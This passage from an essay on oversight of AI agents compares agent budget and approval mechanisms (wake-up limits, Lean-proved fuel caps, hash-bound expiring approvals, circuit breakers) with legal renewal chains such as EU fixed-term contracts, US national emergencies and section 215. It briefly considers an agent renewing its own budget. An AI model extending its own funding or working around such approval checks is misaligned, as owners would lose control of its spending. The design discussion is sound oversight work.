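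L3M also limits wake-ups. An agent waiting for something, such as a letter from another agent, can ask the harness to wake it when a condition becomes true. Each condition has its own budget of wake-ups, and a model can set at most 16 conditions. With a budget of 100, the maintainer's hourly check for bug reports would stop after about four days and $50, instead of running all year. She would then have to decide whether to continue the checks.

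The harness is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. One proof shows that an agent and all the helpers below it cannot use more than the first agent's budget. The proof is stronger evidence than a test because it covers every case within its assumptions, but it applies only to a single batch of loans. Eisenach and colleagues note that later loans and returned fuel need a further proof. In a long chain, an agent would probably lend fuel, get some back and lend it again many times.

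The proofs also do not restrict people. A person can issue a larger grant at any time, and a session without a fuel limit can run until the provider's charges force it to stop. L3M can prevent the maintainer's agent from renewing its own budget, but she can still approve every request without reading it.

It handles an approver's absence better than Autopilot does. When an agent proposes an action that the harness can neither undo nor confine in advance, a second model reviews the proposal, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange. In an unattended session, the default is to refuse the action. The same default would suit requests for money, because the agent would stop instead of spending more while the approver was on holiday.

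### Approvals that expire

When the agent in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code needs approval to run a command, the user can allow it once, for the session or always. "Once" is the default, but "always" remains in force after a restart, according to the editor's documentation. A hurried choice of "always" on the first day can therefore authorize the same command months later, when the program and the agent's task have both changed.

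*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes approvals that cover one exact action and then expire. The approver sees who asked for the action, why, its details and a preview of the changes it would make. The software computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the action and its details, and stores it with the approval. If the agent changes the action or its details, the hash no longer matches and the agent has to ask again.

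The maintainer would then approve "$100 tonight to fix these five bugs" instead of "$100 to continue". The approval would not cover restructuring the program, and it would lapse if the harness crashed and came back a week later. The software would still need a way to recognize that the work had changed, which is easy for a single command and much harder for a night of programming.

L3M already ties approval to exact content in one case. A person can approve a file of build instructions, and the harness stores a hash of the file together with the scripts it calls. Any edit cancels the approval, so an agent cannot get approval for a harmless version and then run a different one. The approval needs no expiry date because the harness can check whether the content still matches the hash.

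Podala Narasimha proposes combining expiring approvals with budgets and *circuit breakers*, which halt an agent after repeated failures and hand the problem to a person. A breaker would also trip when a change did not improve the measurement that had prompted it. A rule like this might have saved the maintainer most of the money she lost on the job that took six nights and was worth $150. If the harness had stopped after two nights with no new tests passing, she would have spent $200 instead of $600. She could still have restarted the agent, but she would have known about its failure as well as its forecast when she decided.

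These proposals are for agents that manage computer clusters. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well they work and acknowledges that approvals cause delay and fatigue. Expiry could make the fatigue worse, because every lapsed approval produces another request, and a maintainer who sees the same request twice in one morning may not read either one.

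## What laws on repeated renewal show

Legislators have used expiring approvals for much longer than software developers have. Temporary jobs, emergency powers and surveillance powers all end after a fixed period unless someone renews them. Some of these chains of renewals are decades old, so they show what can happen to a limit after ten or even forty renewals. No experiment on AI agents has run long enough to show this.

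### Temporary contracts for permanent jobs

An employer can fill a permanent job with a series of short contracts. Each contract ends on schedule, and the worker never knows whether another will follow. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/70/EC* (1999) gave legal force to an agreement between employers' organisations and trade unions that was meant to prevent this. Clause 5 of the agreement lists three safeguards:

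- an objective reason for each renewal
- a maximum total duration for the chain
- a maximum number of renewals

Each member state has to adopt at least one of these measures, unless its law already offers equivalent protection. The maintainer could adopt any of them for her agent by requiring a specific reason for each further $100, capping total spending at $500, or allowing no more than four renewals. The last two are equivalent only if every budget is $100. If the budget doubled with each renewal, four renewals would bring the total to $3,100.

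In *Konstantinos Adeneler and Others v Ellinikos Organismos Galaktos (ELOG)* (2006), the European Court of Justice set out what makes a reason for renewing a contract good enough. Without such a test, requiring a reason looks like the weakest safeguard, since people can usually find one. The case involved eighteen people who had worked for the Greek Milk Organisation, a public-sector body, as samplers, secretaries, technicians and vets. They were employed on a series of eight-month contracts, with gaps of 22 days to almost eleven months, and each person always returned to the same post. When the organisation stopped renewing the contracts in 2003, they asked a Greek court to declare the contracts permanent.

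Under a Greek decree, an employer had an objective reason to renew a fixed-term contract whenever another law required the contract to be fixed-term. The European court rejected this. A reason has to refer to "precise and concrete circumstances" of the work, so that a court can check whether the renewal meets a genuine need and is necessary to meet it. By this standard, "to continue improving the program" is a poor reason for another $100, because it would apply equally well every night. "To fix the file parser, which still fails two of its nine tests" is much better, because the maintainer can check it and it will eventually stop being true.

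The decree also treated contracts as successive only if the gap between them was no longer than 20 working days. The court rejected this too, because an employer could wait 21 working days and start the count again, however many years the worker had been in the job. Monthly spending caps in software have the same weakness, as does a cap on a named task if the agent or the approver can continue the work under a new name.

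Greek law imposes a firmer limit on private employers. If a chain of contracts exceeds two years in total, or includes more than three renewals within two years, the law presumes that the whole chain serves a permanent need, and the worker's contract becomes permanent unless the employer proves otherwise. The rule is not an absolute cap, because renewals with an objective reason remain unlimited.

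### When every renewal has a good reason

Bianca Kücük worked as a clerk for a German court for 11 years on 13 fixed-term contracts, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Successive renewal of short-term contracts not always unlawful, court rules*. She was covering for permanent colleagues on leave. Each contract had a specific reason that anyone could check, yet the office evidently needed an extra clerk almost all the time.

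The European Court of Justice (2012) ruled that covering for absent staff can justify a renewal even if the need for cover turns out to be recurring or permanent. But it added that the authorities can check for abuse by looking at the number of contracts and their total duration. Germany's Federal Labour Court later held that 13 contracts over more than 11 years were a sign of abuse, and sent the case back so the employer could try to show that there was none.

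People who hold the pause view worry that a series of reasonable decisions can add up to something nobody approved, and Kücük's case closely resembles this. The European court's answer was to examine the chain as well as each renewal. A maintainer who carefully judges every morning's request on its merits still hasn't examined the chain.

Later rulings were stricter about jobs that looked permanent from the start. The Law Gazette reports that, in a case María Elena Pérez López brought against Madrid's health service, the court objected to the service using temporary staff to fill permanent posts, with no limit on the duration or number of their contracts. Agence Europe's *Court clarifies concept of successive fixed-term employment relationships* describes a 2020 ruling on other Madrid health workers who had been in their jobs for years. Some had stayed in one post, with their appointments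 renewed automatically each year, because their employer never held the competition to fill it permanently. The court held that these renewals can still count as successive appointments, so an employer cannot escape the rules by letting them happen automatically.

These judgments establish what counts as abuse, but not how often employers go unpunished for it or whether the directive has made it less common.

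### An emergency renewed 47 times

In the 1970s, a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, as Becky Little recounts on the History channel's website. The oldest dated from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and placed two limits on new ones:

- An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days to continue it, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's document service.
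- Each house of Congress must meet at least every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took hostages. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency is still in force. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, is its 47th annual renewal. The emergency would have ended on any anniversary if the president had not renewed it, but it has now lasted longer than the 1933 emergency had when the Senate committee found it.

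The notice gives two reasons: relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the two countries are still implementing their January 1981 agreements. The 2024 and 2025 notices gave these reasons in the same words. Both may well be true, and ending the emergency could disrupt sanctions and legal claims that depend on it. But the first reason would justify renewal every year until the two countries were on good terms, even if the emergency had ended. That reason would probably fail the test that the European court applied to the Greek contracts.

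Iran is the extreme case, but long chains of renewals are common. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), updated to 24 June, lists at least 44 emergencies that the president had renewed in the previous year. Of these, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. In September, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported another renewal of the emergency declared after the attacks of 2001.

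Presidents do let emergencies end. Of the 56 in the table that began before 2016, 32 are no longer being renewed. Most ended because a president revoked them, but a few seem to have lapsed as the law intended. For example, nobody appears to have renewed the emergency that President Obama declared over swine flu in October 2009. The count of 32 slightly overstates how often emergencies end, however, because new emergencies replaced some of the old ones. Six of the 56 are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", and the sixth, from 2001, was still being renewed in 2025.

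A president can also declare a new emergency after an old one lapses. The emergency declared in May 2020 over the security of the electricity grid seems never to have been renewed. In August 2026 the president declared another on the same subject, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). A count of renewals would then restart from zero, as it could for Greek employers after 21 working days.

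### The reviews that Congress skipped

The six-monthly reviews should have caught emergencies that presidents renewed out of habit. The law has called for 94 reviews for Iran alone. But the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023) reports that both houses seem to have read the requirement as an option to vote every six months if a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency. By February 2023, members had submitted only ten eligible resolutions across all emergencies. Soren Dayton of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that Congress had started reviewing emergencies only in 2019.

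The reviews also became much weaker in 1983. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that the original law let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not use vetoes of this kind. Congress can now end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. When Congress voted in 2019 to end an emergency at the border with Mexico, President Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that President Biden signed.

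A change of president has sometimes ended an emergency that the reviews had not. Trump renewed the border emergency on 15 January 2021, and Biden ended it five days later. Trump reinstated it when he returned to office in 2025. The situation at the border hardly changed in those five days in 2021, so Trump's renewal and Biden's termination reflect who was deciding. A new approver is less likely to continue a chain of runs out of habit, but may also stop it for reasons unrelated to how well it is going.

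Diamond, a strong critic of Trump's use of emergency powers, also points to the energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025 and extended a year later without further explanation. The trade emergency may be a clearer example. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. In March he renewed the emergency over trade deficits even though it had lost its main use. There may have been good reasons to do so.

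### How section 215 lapsed

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act shows that a long chain of renewals can still end. Congress passed the act in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. The section let the FBI ask a secret court to order businesses to hand over records and other "tangible things" relevant to investigations of terrorism or espionage. Congress set the power to expire at the end of 2005 because it was broad.

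Over the next 14 years, Congress extended section 215 nine times, for periods of about five weeks to four and a half years. Several extensions changed only the expiry date, which looked like a formality for most of this time. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly, then revived it in a law that banned bulk collection. Supporters needed a new law to keep the power, which gave critics a chance to demand changes.

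Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020, and Congress did not renew it again. The NSA had already abandoned the narrower phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection. Both houses passed bills to extend the power, but the Senate's version added protections that the House's lacked. Trump threatened to veto the legislation, House leaders called off a vote on the Senate's version, and the two houses never agreed on a text.

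Congress therefore never decided to end section 215. Majorities in both houses had voted to keep it in some form, but it lapsed by default because the people who had to agree did not. Under the veto view, a budget would likewise end if an approver were undecided. The drawback of this default is that a power can disappear when most of the people responsible want to keep it.

The stop was also incomplete. Investigators could still use section 215 in investigations that had begun before it expired, and for offences committed before then. For new cases, an older, narrower power to obtain business records came back into force. An agent's work can similarly continue after its budget ends if the harness lets work in progress finish, or if another budget covers the same work.

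### Who had to act

| | Fixed-term jobs in the EU | US national emergencies | Section 215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act to continue | The employer and the worker | The president | The House, the Senate and the president |
| If nobody acted | The contract usually ended | The emergency ended | The power ended |
| Who bore the costs | The employer paid wages, and the worker lived with the insecurity | Mostly people and companies subject to the measures | Mostly people whose records the government collected |
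| Limit on the whole chain | Depends on the country | None | None |

In all three cases the law made stopping the default, so the default cannot explain why one chain reached 47 renewals and another ended. The clearest difference is who could renew. A president who wants to keep using emergency powers can extend them alone. The FBI and the NSA used section 215, but neither could extend it. Extending it required three separate bodies to agree on the same text.

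Under the earlier formula for average chain length, an approver who grants 90% of renewals allows ten episodes. If three approvers each grant 90% independently, all three agree only 73% of the time, and the average falls to 3.7 episodes. Real approvers influence one another, particularly when two of them belong to the same party, so the effect in Congress was probably smaller. The nine extensions also show that needing three approvals didn't make refusal likely until people learned something new about how the government was using the power.

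The difference is harder to explain by who bears the burden. Presidents bear little of the burden of the sanctions they renew, but members of Congress did not directly bear the burden of section 215 either. They did have to vote on it in public, which may have made them think harder than a president does when signing a routine notice. The maintainer pays each $100 herself, so she has a better reason than presidents or members of Congress to notice waste. An employee who approves an agent's spending from the company's budget lacks that reason and is closer to the funder in the soft budget constraint problem.

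Section 215 ended without a limit on the whole chain, but this took more than 18 years. The Greek rule for private employers applies after two years and, like a cumulative cap in software, doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

Some members of Congress want emergencies to work more like section 215. An emergency now stays in place if Congress does nothing. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), introduced in the House in June, would require congressional approval of emergency declarations. An earlier House bill would end an emergency after a year unless the president renewed it and Congress passed a law approving the renewal.

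The three bodies of law differ in many ways, and section 215 is a single case, so they cannot show how much longer a chain becomes when one person can renew it alone. But the Iran emergency has lasted 47 years even though it ends by default unless renewed, which makes it doubtful that stopping by default is enough to keep a limit meaningful.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

Legal review is much slower than software. The Greek workers' contracts ended in 2003, but the European court did not rule until 2006, and the case then had to return to Greece. In three years, the maintainer's agent could run on more than 1,000 nights and spend over $100,000. A review years later can compensate a worker, but it cannot return money spent on tokens or recover a deleted file. Any check on an agent has to work within days, so software probably has to do most of the checking.

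Agents also require far more decisions. The president's 44 renewals come to fewer than one a week, and they tend to come in batches. On 24 March 2026 he renewed four emergencies, concerning South Sudan, cyberattacks, Russia and trade. The maintainer faces 365 requests a year from one agent, and a company with 1,000 such agents would face 365,000, too many to debate one by one. But the company could let one person grant ordinary renewals and require several people to agree before anyone raises a cumulative cap, which would limit the slow procedure to a few decisions.

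The employment rules also differ in purpose. The European court describes stable employment as a major element in the protection of workers, and the directive limits short contracts because workers generally want permanent ones, so making the contract permanent is a remedy. Making a chain of $100 budgets permanent would give the agent the open-ended funding that the maintainer was trying to avoid. Stopping an agent just before its cap is also an intended use of the cap, whereas an employer who lets a worker go just before the two-year limit defeats the purpose of the rule.

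The presumption behind the Greek rule could still help her. After three renewals, the harness could ask her to approve the work as a permanent project with a yearly budget, rather than as a short job that needs one more night. She may be happy to pay $100 a night for software that keeps improving, but she would then have to agree to spend $36,500 a year.
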